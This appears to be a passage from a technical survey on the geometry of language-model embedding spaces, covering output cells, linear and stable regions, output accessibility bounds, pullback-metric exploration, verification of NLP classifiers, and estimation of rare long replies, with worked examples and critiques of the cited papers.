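The model predicts A, although C's centre is the nearest of the three. The model predicts C only in a wedge to the lower left, which contains (−1, −1). C's own centre is outside this wedge, because A and B both score 2 there and C scores 1.

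A token can also have no cell. If we add a token D with output vector (1.6, 1.6), its score is always 0.3 times A's plus 0.3 times B's plus 0.4 times C's. This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the highest of the three scores, and D never wins outright. Ma and Wolfinger overlook this possibility when they count one cell per token. For a real model, a linear program can check whether a token has a cell.

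The model's predictions determine the cells but not the centres. Adding the same vector to every $W_j$ changes all the scores by the same amount, so every centre moves but the probabilities stay the same. Similarly, Su and Liu place the centres at the key vectors, whereas Ma and Wolfinger's formula would place them at the key vectors multiplied by one half, and both choices give the same cells.

This affects one of Ma and Wolfinger's applications, a domination score equal to the difference between two tokens' weights minus the squared distance between their centres. When the score is positive, they conclude that the second token's cell lies inside the first's, as the concept "dog" lies inside "animal". In the example, A's domination score over C is 4 − 0.5 − 2.5 = 1. But C's cell is not inside A's, since the cells of a power diagram do not overlap. A positive score only means that A is more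 probable than C at C's centre. Adding (−4, −4) to all three output vectors changes the score from 1 to −3 without changing the predictions.

In Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, the score still placed 59% to 88% of words under the correct category, depending on whether the category was animals, plants, events or cognition. An earlier method placed 42% to 56% correctly. The output vectors evidently contain information about categories, but that information can't take the form of one cell inside another.

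A text lands in a token's output cell exactly when the model rates that token most likely to come next. One such prompt shows that text can reach the cell, but reveals little about the rest of it. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) shows a flat slice through the space of final hidden states for Qwen2-0.5B. The slice passes through the states for "The quick brown fox", "https://" and "In a distant future", which fall in the cells for "jumps", "www" and a comma. It also cuts through the cells of many other tokens, but only these three points are known to come from text.

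### Carrying the cells back through the layers

Ma and Wolfinger also want to label regions in earlier layers by the token they eventually lead to. They begin with a prompt of one token. Attention then has only one position, so its weight is always 1 and the attention step is linear. If the feed-forward layers use ReLU and there is no normalisation, the whole network is piecewise linear. The theorem is correct, but GPT-2 has only 50,257 one-token prompts, so running them all is quicker than working out the regions.

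Most current models have smooth activations, each of which Ma and Wolfinger replace with a small ReLU network. The resulting model has to match the original to within a tolerance $\epsilon$ only on a chosen dataset. They justify this by noting that natural language occupies only part of the space. But, like the toy networks $f$ and $g$, two such models can match on every text in the dataset and have different regions between those texts.

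The number of regions also depends on the tolerance, so it reflects the approximation at least as much as the model. If we approximate GELU by straight pieces of width $h$ that meet the curve at their ends, the error is at most about $0.1h^2$. Tightening the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.00001 reduces the allowed width from 0.1 to 0.01, so each neuron contributes ten times as many boundaries.

A single linear region can also contain points that lead to different tokens. In the small two-input network from the beginning, the upper right quadrant is a single linear region, but the decision boundary runs diagonally through it. The region's label would therefore depend on which point we used to determine the label. To get consistent labels, we have to subdivide the linear regions along the decision boundaries.

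For longer prompts, Ma and Wolfinger separate what a position receives from other positions from what it computes by itself. They picture the hidden state as flowing through the regions of the one-token network and jumping from one region to another whenever it receives information from other positions. This leads to a practical tool, the Geometric Lens, which takes a hidden state from some layer, makes that position attend only to itself in all later layers, and reads off the model's prediction.

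They tried the lens on prompts that describe a fictional world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then end with "The Louvre is located in the city of". The correct answer is still Paris, but models usually answered with one of the two swapped cities. Across four models and three sets of such prompts, the models' own answers were right 0% to 19% of the time. Applying the lens at layer 20 gave the right city 6% to 61% of the time, at least as often as either of two existing lenses in every case.

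The lens runs the model with restricted attention, so it does not depend on the ReLU replacement or on exact regions. It starts from the hidden state of a real text, so we know that text can reach that point. The computation after that, however, differs from anything the model does when it reads the text. The experiment is good evidence that the hidden state at layer 20 contained information about Paris, but weaker evidence that the model was "thinking" of Paris in some region with that meaning.

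### A linear map for one input

A different approach gives up on regions and makes the model exactly linear at a single input. Each of the nonlinear steps multiplies something linear by a factor that depends on the input. Attention multiplies the vectors $Vx_s$ by the attention weights, normalisation multiplies a vector by one over its size, and GELU multiplies $x$ by a probability. We can run the model on a prompt, record all these factors, and then treat them as constants. Elhage and colleagues already noted that attention is linear once its weights are fixed, and Su and Liu make the same point about normalisation. Only additions and multiplications by fixed matrices remain, so the output becomes

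$$y = \sum_i J_i x_i + c,$$

with one matrix $J_i$ for the input vector at each position and a constant $c$ from the model's biases. For the prompt we started from, this reproduces the model's output exactly, apart from rounding.

The recorded factors are generally wrong for any other input. For example, GELU's factor at $x=1$ is 0.841, so the frozen version is $0.841x$, which matches GELU's output at that point but not its slope. At $x=1.1$, the frozen version gives 0.925, while the true value is 0.951. The ordinary tangent at $x=1$ gives 0.950 because it accounts for the change in the factor as well as the change in $x$.

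Exactness at one point is also a weak property. For any nonzero input $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $yx^{\top}/\lVert x\rVert^2$ sends $x$ to $y$, whatever the network does. The frozen map is more useful because it follows the model's own steps and lets us divide the score of a predicted token into contributions from the tokens of the prompt. Those contributions describe one run of the model and don't predict the effect of replacing a token, since the replacement would also change the attention weights, the norms and the activations. To find out whether a token with a large contribution matters, we have to edit the prompt and run the model again.

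With this method, the point certainly corresponds to a text, but it has no region around it because the frozen map may not hold even for the nearest vectors, let alone for another prompt.

### Regions where the output barely changes

Instead of exact linear regions, we can look for regions where the model's output stays nearly the same. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, searched for these in two families of models, OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. They took the hidden states $A$ and $B$ of two prompts after the first layer, at the last position. They then ran the first prompt again but replaced $A$ with

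$$A + \alpha(B-A)$$

for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. For each value, they measured how far the last layer's output had moved from its original position, as a fraction of the distance it had moved at $\alpha = 1$.

For 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, the typical curve was flat at first, rose steeply in the middle and was flat again at the end, much like the curve for mixtures of two token embeddings. Curves for models with random weights were close to straight lines. The curves became steeper during training and were steeper in larger models. The steepening levelled off earlier in the smaller OLMo model.

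Two-dimensional slices show the same development. Janiak and colleagues drew a plane through the hidden states of three prompts and coloured each point by how closely its output resembled that of each prompt. Before training, the colours for OLMo-7B blended smoothly. By 2,750 billion training tokens, they had formed solid areas with sharp borders. In some slices, one region appears to have split into several during training. The steeper curves could therefore come from more regions, sharper borders between them, or both.

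They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and they don't explain the exception. Backour later found that mixtures of two words collapse in Gemma 4, so the exception may not apply to every Gemma model, although that experiment mixed vectors at the input layer.

Janiak and colleagues believe that the regions correspond to meaning. For a few hand-written pairs of similar prompts, such as a sentence ending in "a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "a cloud of dust", the curves were nearly straight, which they interpret as both prompts lying in one region. But they scale every curve to end at 1, regardless of how much the output changes in total. A straight curve therefore shows that the output changed steadily, but we would need the unscaled distances to know whether the change was small.

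In the larger sample from Qwen2-0.5B, all the pairs with the gentlest curves had the same last token, while the pairs with the steepest curves had different ones. Only one layer has processed the last token by this stage, so its hidden state probably still depends heavily on which token it is. The regions may therefore partly reflect which token comes last, but this can't be the whole explanation, since "mist" and "dust" are different tokens.

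The regions seem to be much larger than polytopes. Janiak and colleagues counted how many units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B had opposite signs at the two ends of a line. Typically, hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 units did, although the output usually jumped only once along the line. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, because they did not measure the size or number of the regions. Qwen2's units are also smooth, so a change of sign marks the border of a polytope only approximately.

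Each line starts at the first prompt's hidden states. At $\alpha = 1$, the last position has the second prompt's hidden state, while all earlier positions still have the first prompt's. When the two prompts differ only in their last token, the model computes exactly these states for the second prompt. For the 1,000 unrelated pairs, neither prompt produces this combination, so only the starting point of each line corresponds to a real text.

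To see whether the stable region around one prompt's hidden state contains other texts, we could record the hidden states of many other prompts, insert each into the first prompt's run, and keep those that leave the output nearly unchanged. We could then check whether the prompts in the region have related meanings or merely the same last token. For GPT-2, testing every two-token prompt would take about a month at 1,000 per second, but testing every three-token prompt would take about 4,000 years. For longer texts, a search could therefore show that a region contains other prompts, but finding none wouldn't prove that none exist.

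### Regions for the next $n$ tokens

An output cell fixes only the next token. The regions become smaller if we also fix the second token, the third and so on, and Meyer and colleagues ask at what point they become too small for any prompt to reach. They allow a prompt to be any sequence of $m$ vectors within a certain distance of zero, whether or not the vectors belong to tokens. The model writes text by always choosing its most likely next token, so each possible output of $n$ tokens has a region of prompts that lead to it.

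With a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal V|$, there are $|\mathcal V|^n$ possible outputs, and together their regions fill a fixed volume. The average volume of a region therefore falls by a factor of $|\mathcal V|$ with each extra token, or 50,257 for GPT-2. A real model stores numbers with limited precision, so it can't distinguish prompts that are closer together than some distance $\varepsilon$. Meyer and colleagues call an output accessible if its region is large enough to contain a ball of that diameter. If $r$ is the largest allowed size of a vector and $d$ its number of coordinates, at most

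$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

such balls fit without overlapping, so no more outputs than this are accessible. Once $|\mathcal V|^n$ exceeds this number, some outputs of length $n$ are out of reach. The longest length at which every output could still be accessible is thus proportional to the length of the prompt.

The limit is generous. Suppose that each of GPT-2's 768 coordinates can take 65,536 distinguishable values. One prompt vector could then select among all possible outputs of up to

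$$768 \times \frac{\ln 65{,}536}{\ln 50{,}257} \approx 787$$

tokens. This is possible because the volume is spread over so many dimensions. Dividing it by 50,257 shrinks a region's width by only 1.4% in each direction.

Beyond the critical length, the share of outputs a transformer can produce falls exponentially. Meyer and colleagues also prove that a transformer can produce only finitely many different outputs, even with arbitrarily long prompts. They report that their bound was within a factor of ten of what models could produce in experiments across several architectures and model sizes. They think the result explains why models that copy short sequences almost perfectly fail abruptly on longer ones.

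"Inaccessible" here means only that the model cannot produce the output by always choosing the most likely token. A model that samples its tokens at random can still produce an inaccessible output, but never with a probability above 50%. If an output had a higher probability, each of its tokens would also have a probability above 50% and would therefore be the most likely token at its step, so always choosing the most likely token would produce the same output.

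A limit that applies to all allowed vectors also applies to text, since token embeddings are among those vectors, but counting the possible prompts gives a far stricter limit for text. GPT-2 has $50{,}257^m$ prompts of $m$ tokens, and each leads to one output when the model always chooses the most likely token. These prompts can therefore reach at most 0.002% of the outputs that are one token longer than the prompt. A single freely chosen vector might be able to select any output of hundreds of tokens, but a one-token prompt can select from at most 50,257 outputs, whatever their length.

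An output can thus be accessible in Meyer and colleagues' sense even if no text of the same length leads to it. The obvious way to show that some text leads to an output is to ask the model to repeat the output and check that it does. Such a prompt is always longer than the output it contains, which is consistent with the counting limit, and it stops working when the output is too long for the model to copy. A different prompt may still work for longer outputs, but there are too many prompts to test them all.

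## Getting from a region of embedding space back to sentences

Two lines of research compute a region of embedding space and use it to draw conclusions about text. One follows curves along which a model's output stays constant, to find inputs that the model treats as equivalent. The other tries to prove that a classifier assigns the same class to every point in a box. Both produce results about vectors, so a claim about sentences requires a further step from those vectors back to text.

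### Curves of constant output

Let $J$ be a network's Jacobian at some input, which is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input coordinate. A small step $v$ moves the output by about $Jv$, and the squared length of that movement is

$$\lVert Jv\rVert^2 = v^{\top} J^{\top} J\, v .$$

The matrix $g = J^{\top}J$ is the pullback metric. A step along an eigenvector of $g$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ moves the output $\sqrt\lambda$ times as far as it moves the input. If $\lambda$ is zero, the output doesn't change to first order. A curve that always follows these zero directions keeps the output constant. Different points on this curve are distance zero apart, so the pullback metric is usually not a metric in the strict sense.

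Take a function with two inputs, $N(x_1,x_2) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$. At the point (3, 4), the output is 25, the Jacobian is (6, 8), and

$$g = \begin{pmatrix} 36 & 48 \\ 48 & 64 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue 100 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and eigenvalue 0 in the direction (0.8, −0.6). The zero direction runs along the circle of radius 5, where the output is 25 everywhere.

A text classifier has far more zero directions. A 20-token sentence in the standard version of BERT has 20 × 768 = 15,360 input coordinates. If the classifier has three outputs, $g$ has at most three nonzero eigenvalues, which leaves at least 15,357 independent directions that don't affect the output. But two different sentences will hardly ever get exactly the same probabilities, so the set of equal-output vectors around a sentence probably contains no other sentence.

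*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (2022) sets out the theory for neural networks in general. Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues apply it to transformers in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (2024). They assume that the input space is an open, path-connected manifold, so every point has room around it in all directions and a curve can join any two points. They also assume that each layer is smooth and consists of a matrix of full rank, a constant, and a smooth function with a smooth inverse.

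Embedding space meets the first assumption, but the set of token sequences does not. Token sequences are isolated points, so a curve that passes only through sentences can never leave the one it starts at. Transformers don't fully meet the second assumption either, because attention multiplies functions of the input together and GELU has no inverse (it gives about −0.154 at both −0.5 and −1.05). This weakens the theorems about the overall shape of the equal-output sets, but a small step in a zero direction still barely changes the output of any differentiable network.

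### Turning the curve into sentences

Benfenati and colleagues use two algorithms. SiMEC is designed to stay among inputs with the same output. At each step it computes $g$, randomly picks a direction whose eigenvalue is zero, and moves a distance of $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $g$. SiMExp is designed to change the output, so it picks a direction with a nonzero eigenvalue and moves twice as far.

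Straight steps can't follow a curve exactly. In the example, SiMEC's first step has length 0.1 and raises the output from 25 to 25.01. Every later step also moves slightly outwards, and after 1,000 steps the output is about 33.5. Smaller steps reduce this drift, but more of them are needed to cover the same distance.

The resulting vectors match no tokens, so Benfenati and colleagues convert them to text in two stages. They first cap the vectors, forcing them back into the range of the original inputs' embeddings. They then feed the capped vectors to a second BERT, trained to fill in missing words, and take its five highest-scoring tokens at each position they are exploring. Each of these replaces the original token to give a new sentence. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) had already noted that the curves can leave the region where the training data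 lie, and one version of its algorithm accounts for this.

Capping can move a vector off its equal-output curve, and decoding replaces it with the embedding of a token that may be far away. The theorem guarantees nothing about the result. Benfenati and colleagues acknowledge that the steps and the decoded sentences do not correspond one to one, and say they are mainly interested in the embedding space, not the space of sentences.

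The main text experiment ran both algorithms, SiMEC and SiMExp, for 1,000 steps on eight sentences that ChatGPT had written to test a BERT hate-speech classifier. The classifier was then run on the decoded sentences. Some of SiMEC's sentences changed class, although the method is meant to preserve the output. Among the sentences that changed class, the probability of the original class stayed roughly constant for SiMEC and tended to be lower for SiMExp, so the direction of travel still had some effect after decoding.

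It is hard to tell how much the geometry contributed, because a fill-in-the-blank model produces plausible replacements without a curve, and the text experiment compares the two algorithms only with each other. In a similar test on a BERT model that fills in missing words, SiMExp did not lower the probability of the original prediction among the sentences that kept that prediction.

The method is also slow. In a timing test on 16 sentences, 1,000 steps took an average of 7,089 seconds per sentence, or nearly two hours. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, so a 20-token sentence has about 600,000 neighbours that differ in one token. Running the classifier on all of them at 1,000 sentences per second would take ten minutes, and it would test actual text rather than points in embedding space.

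One of Benfenati and colleagues' results does not require decoding. They use the eigenvalues of $g$ at a sentence's own embeddings to score how important each token is, and compare the scores with words that human annotators had marked as the reason for a label. The average cosine similarity was 0.707, about the same as for Relevancy (0.700) and higher than for Attention Rollout (0.583), two existing methods. The sentences are real, but the scores still describe small movements away from token embeddings, which no edit to the text can make. The scores can also depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates can alter the nonzero eigenvalues, although it maps zero directions to zero directions.

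### What a verifier proves

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region $S$ of its input space and a class $c$, and tries to prove that the network assigns every point of $S$ to $c$. Because $S$ contains infinitely many points, the proof has to cover all of them at once.

The simplest method propagates intervals through the network. The small network from the beginning computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-1$ and outputs "yes" when the result is zero or more. If both inputs lie between 0.6 and 1, so do both ReLUs, and the result is at least 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so the output is "yes" throughout that box. If the inputs can go down to 0.4, the proof correctly fails, because the result at (0.4, 0.4) is −0.2.

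Interval methods can also fail to prove a claim that is true. For $x$ between 1 and 2, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ equals $x$, so it is never below 1. But interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, without using the fact that both depend on the same $x$. It subtracts a number between 1 and 2 from a number between 2 and 4, which only shows that the result is at least 0. An incomplete verifier such as ERAN uses tighter bounds than these but may still return "unknown". A complete one such as Marabou splits the problem into cases until it finds either a proof or a counterexample, which takes more computation.

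For text, we also need to know which sentences lie in the region. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a geometric region and the sentences it is meant to represent. A region may contain almost no sentences, which makes a correct proof about it useless. It may also contain sentences with the wrong meaning, and the proof then guarantees a wrong answer for them.

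### Boxes around rewordings

Casadio and colleagues measured both problems for two safety filters, one that detects questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one that detects medical questions. An encoder, itself a language model, turns the whole sentence into a vector, and a small two-layer classifier with 30 inputs sorts the vectors. The verifier examines only the classifier. Each sentence is a single point in this space, unlike in the token embedding space of earlier sections.

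They built two kinds of region. A geometric subspace is a cube of fixed size around the vector of one sentence. A semantic subspace is the smallest box around the vectors of a sentence's rewordings, which they generated by adding typing errors, changing words or having a language model rephrase the whole sentence. To make the boxes tighter, they first rotated the axes to fit the data.

The table shows the percentage of regions that ERAN could verify for an ordinarily trained classifier, and the percentage of a large set of automatically generated rewordings that fell inside a region, whether or not that region was verified.

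| Regions | Robot: verified | Robot: rewordings inside | Medical: verified | Medical: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes with sides of 0.01 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes with sides of 0.1 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One large box | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

Almost all of the smallest cubes can be verified, but they contain almost no rewordings (10 of 11,209 in the medical test). On the robot questions, boxes around rewordings did better than cubes of similar volume, so shape matters as well as size. A region's volume is a poor guide to how much text it contains. All the boxes around robot questions together fill about $6\times10^{-23}$ of the box that encloses the training data, yet they contain nearly half of the rewordings.

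A complete verifier and better training raised the share of boxes that could be verified. Marabou verified 11.69% of the boxes around robot questions and 61.57% of those around medical ones. Casadio and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on the worst vectors a gradient search found inside the boxes, and Marabou verified 45.12% of the robot boxes and 82.24% of the medical ones. A newer verifier, αβ-CROWN, reached 88.41% on the medical boxes.

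To measure how much text a proof covers, we have to count only the rewordings inside verified boxes. A second set of experiments did this, with stronger rewordings from the language model Vicuna. In the best case, Marabou verified 21.89% of the robot boxes and 73.47% of the medical ones, and the verified boxes contained 21.65% and 70.60% of the rewordings. These last two figures may overstate coverage, because the rewordings counted may be the same ones that Casadio and colleagues generated to build the boxes. The two sets are equal in number, and a box always contains the rewordings that define it. If they are the same set, the share of rewordings covered would closely follow the share of boxes verified, as it does here, and we could infer little from it about wordings that nobody had generated in advance.

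The second problem, sentences with the wrong meaning, was rare. In the best robot classifier, three verified boxes contained sentences that don't ask about robots, including "You a chump", a variation on "Are you a chump?". Rewording can also change a sentence's meaning before it is encoded. Vicuna turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. Two people checked 50 of its rewordings from the robot data. One judged the original label still correct for 78% of them, and the other for 70%.

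Another limitation is that nobody can list the sentences in a verified box. To find out whether a new sentence is covered, we have to run the encoder on it. Running the small classifier on the result then takes almost no extra compute and shows directly how the sentence is classified. The proof adds a guarantee in advance, but only for whatever sentences the encoder maps into the box.

### Boxes around words

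Several earlier methods that Casadio and colleagues review work with word embeddings instead, where it is easier to say which texts a proof covers. Suppose that each word in a 20-word sentence has four acceptable replacements. We can draw a box around the five embeddings at each position and verify all 20 boxes together. The proof then covers

$$5^{20} \approx 9.5\times10^{13}$$

sentences, which would take about 3,000 years to test at 1,000 per second. This is the strongest case for using continuous regions with discrete inputs, because the region makes a very large finite check manageable.

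Other methods draw a small ball around each embedding without checking which words lie inside. If the ball's radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other token embedding, the proof covers only the original sentence, and running the model once on that sentence would establish the same result.

Model size severely limited verification when Casadio and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024. The deterministic methods they list for transformers handled about a million parameters. αβ-CROWN, which they describe as the best-performing verifier, could handle tens of millions, but BERT has about 110 million and large language models have billions. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote, had reached models with about a billion parameters, but its guarantees apply to the voting system rather than the original model and have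 a small probability of being wrong. The edit-distance guarantees published in 2025 avoid the embedding gap because they apply to strings, but they don't yet cover transformers.

Casadio and colleagues propose to verify a small filter and put it in front of a large model. For example, the filter could send medical questions to a system with fixed answers. The proof would cover the filter's decision on certain inputs, and the large model's behaviour would remain unverified.

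### Rounding to the nearest token

The most direct way to turn a vector back into text is to replace it with the token whose embedding is closest. The vectors that map to a given token form a Voronoi cell, which is convex and has flat sides. Each cell contains its own token's embedding as long as no two tokens share one. Choosing the token with the highest dot product instead doesn't guarantee this.

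Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use rounding to define a probability distribution over prompts. They want to estimate how often a model does something rare and costly, such as writing 20,000 tokens in reply to a short prompt. They draw a vector $z$ of 200 independent standard normal numbers and compute a vector for each of 40 positions:

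$$e_\ell(z) = \mu + C^{1/2} Q R_\ell\, z .$$

Here $\mu$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the token embeddings of a small helper model, $Q$ places the 200 numbers in the helper's embedding space, and $R_\ell$ is a different random rotation (possibly with a reflection) for each position. The method rounds each of the 40 vectors to the helper's nearest token, turns the tokens into text and sends the text to the model under test. That model never receives an off-token vector, so the method also works on commercial models that only accept text.

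A version with one random number, $z$, and two positions shows what rounding does. Tokens A, B and C lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and the two positions receive $z$ and $-z$. Rounding to the nearest token puts the borders between cells at 0.5 and 2.

| Range of $z$ | Text | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| below −2 | AC | 2.3% |
| −2 to −0.5 | AB | 28.6% |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | AA | 38.3% |
| 0.5 to 2 | BA | 28.6% |
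| above 2 | CA | 2.3% |

The text is the same throughout each range, so the response is too if the model always chooses its most likely next token. A graph of the response's length against $z$ is therefore a series of flat steps. Its slope is zero inside every cell and undefined where the length jumps, so the gradient can't be used to tell which neighbouring cell is worse. Only five of the nine possible two-token texts occur, because a single number controls both positions. In the full construction, the cells are convex regions of a 200-dimensional space, and the probability of a token sequence is the probability that $z$ falls in its cell. Different token sequences can spell the same text, so one prompt can correspond to several cells.

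Rounding removes all variation within a cell, although a model that receives the vectors directly may respond strongly to that variation, as it does to soft prompts that round to unrelated text. A SiMEC curve could take many steps inside one cell, and its rounded text would not change until the curve crossed into another cell.

Eshra and colleagues report probabilities for real texts, but these probabilities depend on the geometry used to generate the texts. Across ten models with published weights, and with Qwen3-0.6B as the helper, the estimated probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. For an older 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the estimate was 0.93% with that helper and 54.5% with the model's own embeddings. Replacing the formula above with a plain random projection, while keeping the same random numbers,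 reduced the older Nemotron's median reply from the limit of about 20,000 tokens to 592. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as controlled reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often such long replies occur in actual use.

### Proofs carry over to text, but counterexamples may not

If a verifier proves that a network assigns every point in a region $S$ to class $c$, the result holds for every sentence in $S$, even if we don't know which sentences those are or whether there are any. If the verifier instead finds a point in $S$ that the network assigns to a different class, that point is probably not a sentence, and the network may still assign every sentence in $S$ to $c$.

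The toy network $g$ from earlier gives the answer "no" for both of its tokens, at 0 and 1, but "yes" between 4/9 and 4/7. A verifier checking whether the answer is "no" on the whole interval from 0 to 1 would correctly report that it isn't, and might return the counterexample 0.45, where the output is 2.05. Rounding 0.45 to the nearest token gives A, for which the answer is "no". The network does give the wrong answer at 0.45, but this doesn't correspond to a failure on any text.

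With token embeddings, we can check a counterexample by rounding it to tokens and running the model on the result. If the answer is still wrong, we have found a real failure. If it is right, another text in the region might still fail. We can then divide the region into smaller ones and try again, or test its token sequences one by one if there are few enough. With a sentence encoder, we can't round this way because no table lists the vectors of all sentences. We have to search for a sentence that the encoder places near the counterexample, and failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

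For the same reason, a low verification rate is weak evidence that a classifier is unreliable. ERAN verified 1.80% of the boxes around robot questions, but the classifier may still have classified rewordings correctly in the other 98.20%. ERAN's bounds may have been too loose, as Marabou's higher rate suggests, or the classifier may have failed only at points that no sentence maps to.

Training a classifier to be right at vectors that no sentence produces can make it worse on text. Casadio and colleagues retrained classifiers to give the same answer throughout each box. With a 2.7-billion-parameter sentence encoder, this raised the share of robot questions caught from 87.29% to 99.80%, but lowered the share of flagged sentences that really were robot questions from 96.74% to 60.18%. With a much smaller encoder, the latter share fell only from 95.68% to 84.97%. The drop might be acceptable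 in a filter where missed questions matter more than false alarms, but part of it may come from protecting vectors that never occur.

Eshra and colleagues' method has the opposite strengths. Every failure it finds comes with a prompt that anyone can test, but it cannot prove that there are no failures, however many prompts it tries. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they estimated a 0.034% probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, although they checked the accuracy of their estimates only for more common events. If that is right, 1,000 random draws from the same distribution would miss the behaviour about 70% of the time. Their method found it with 3,700 queries by concentrating on prompts that already led to long replies.
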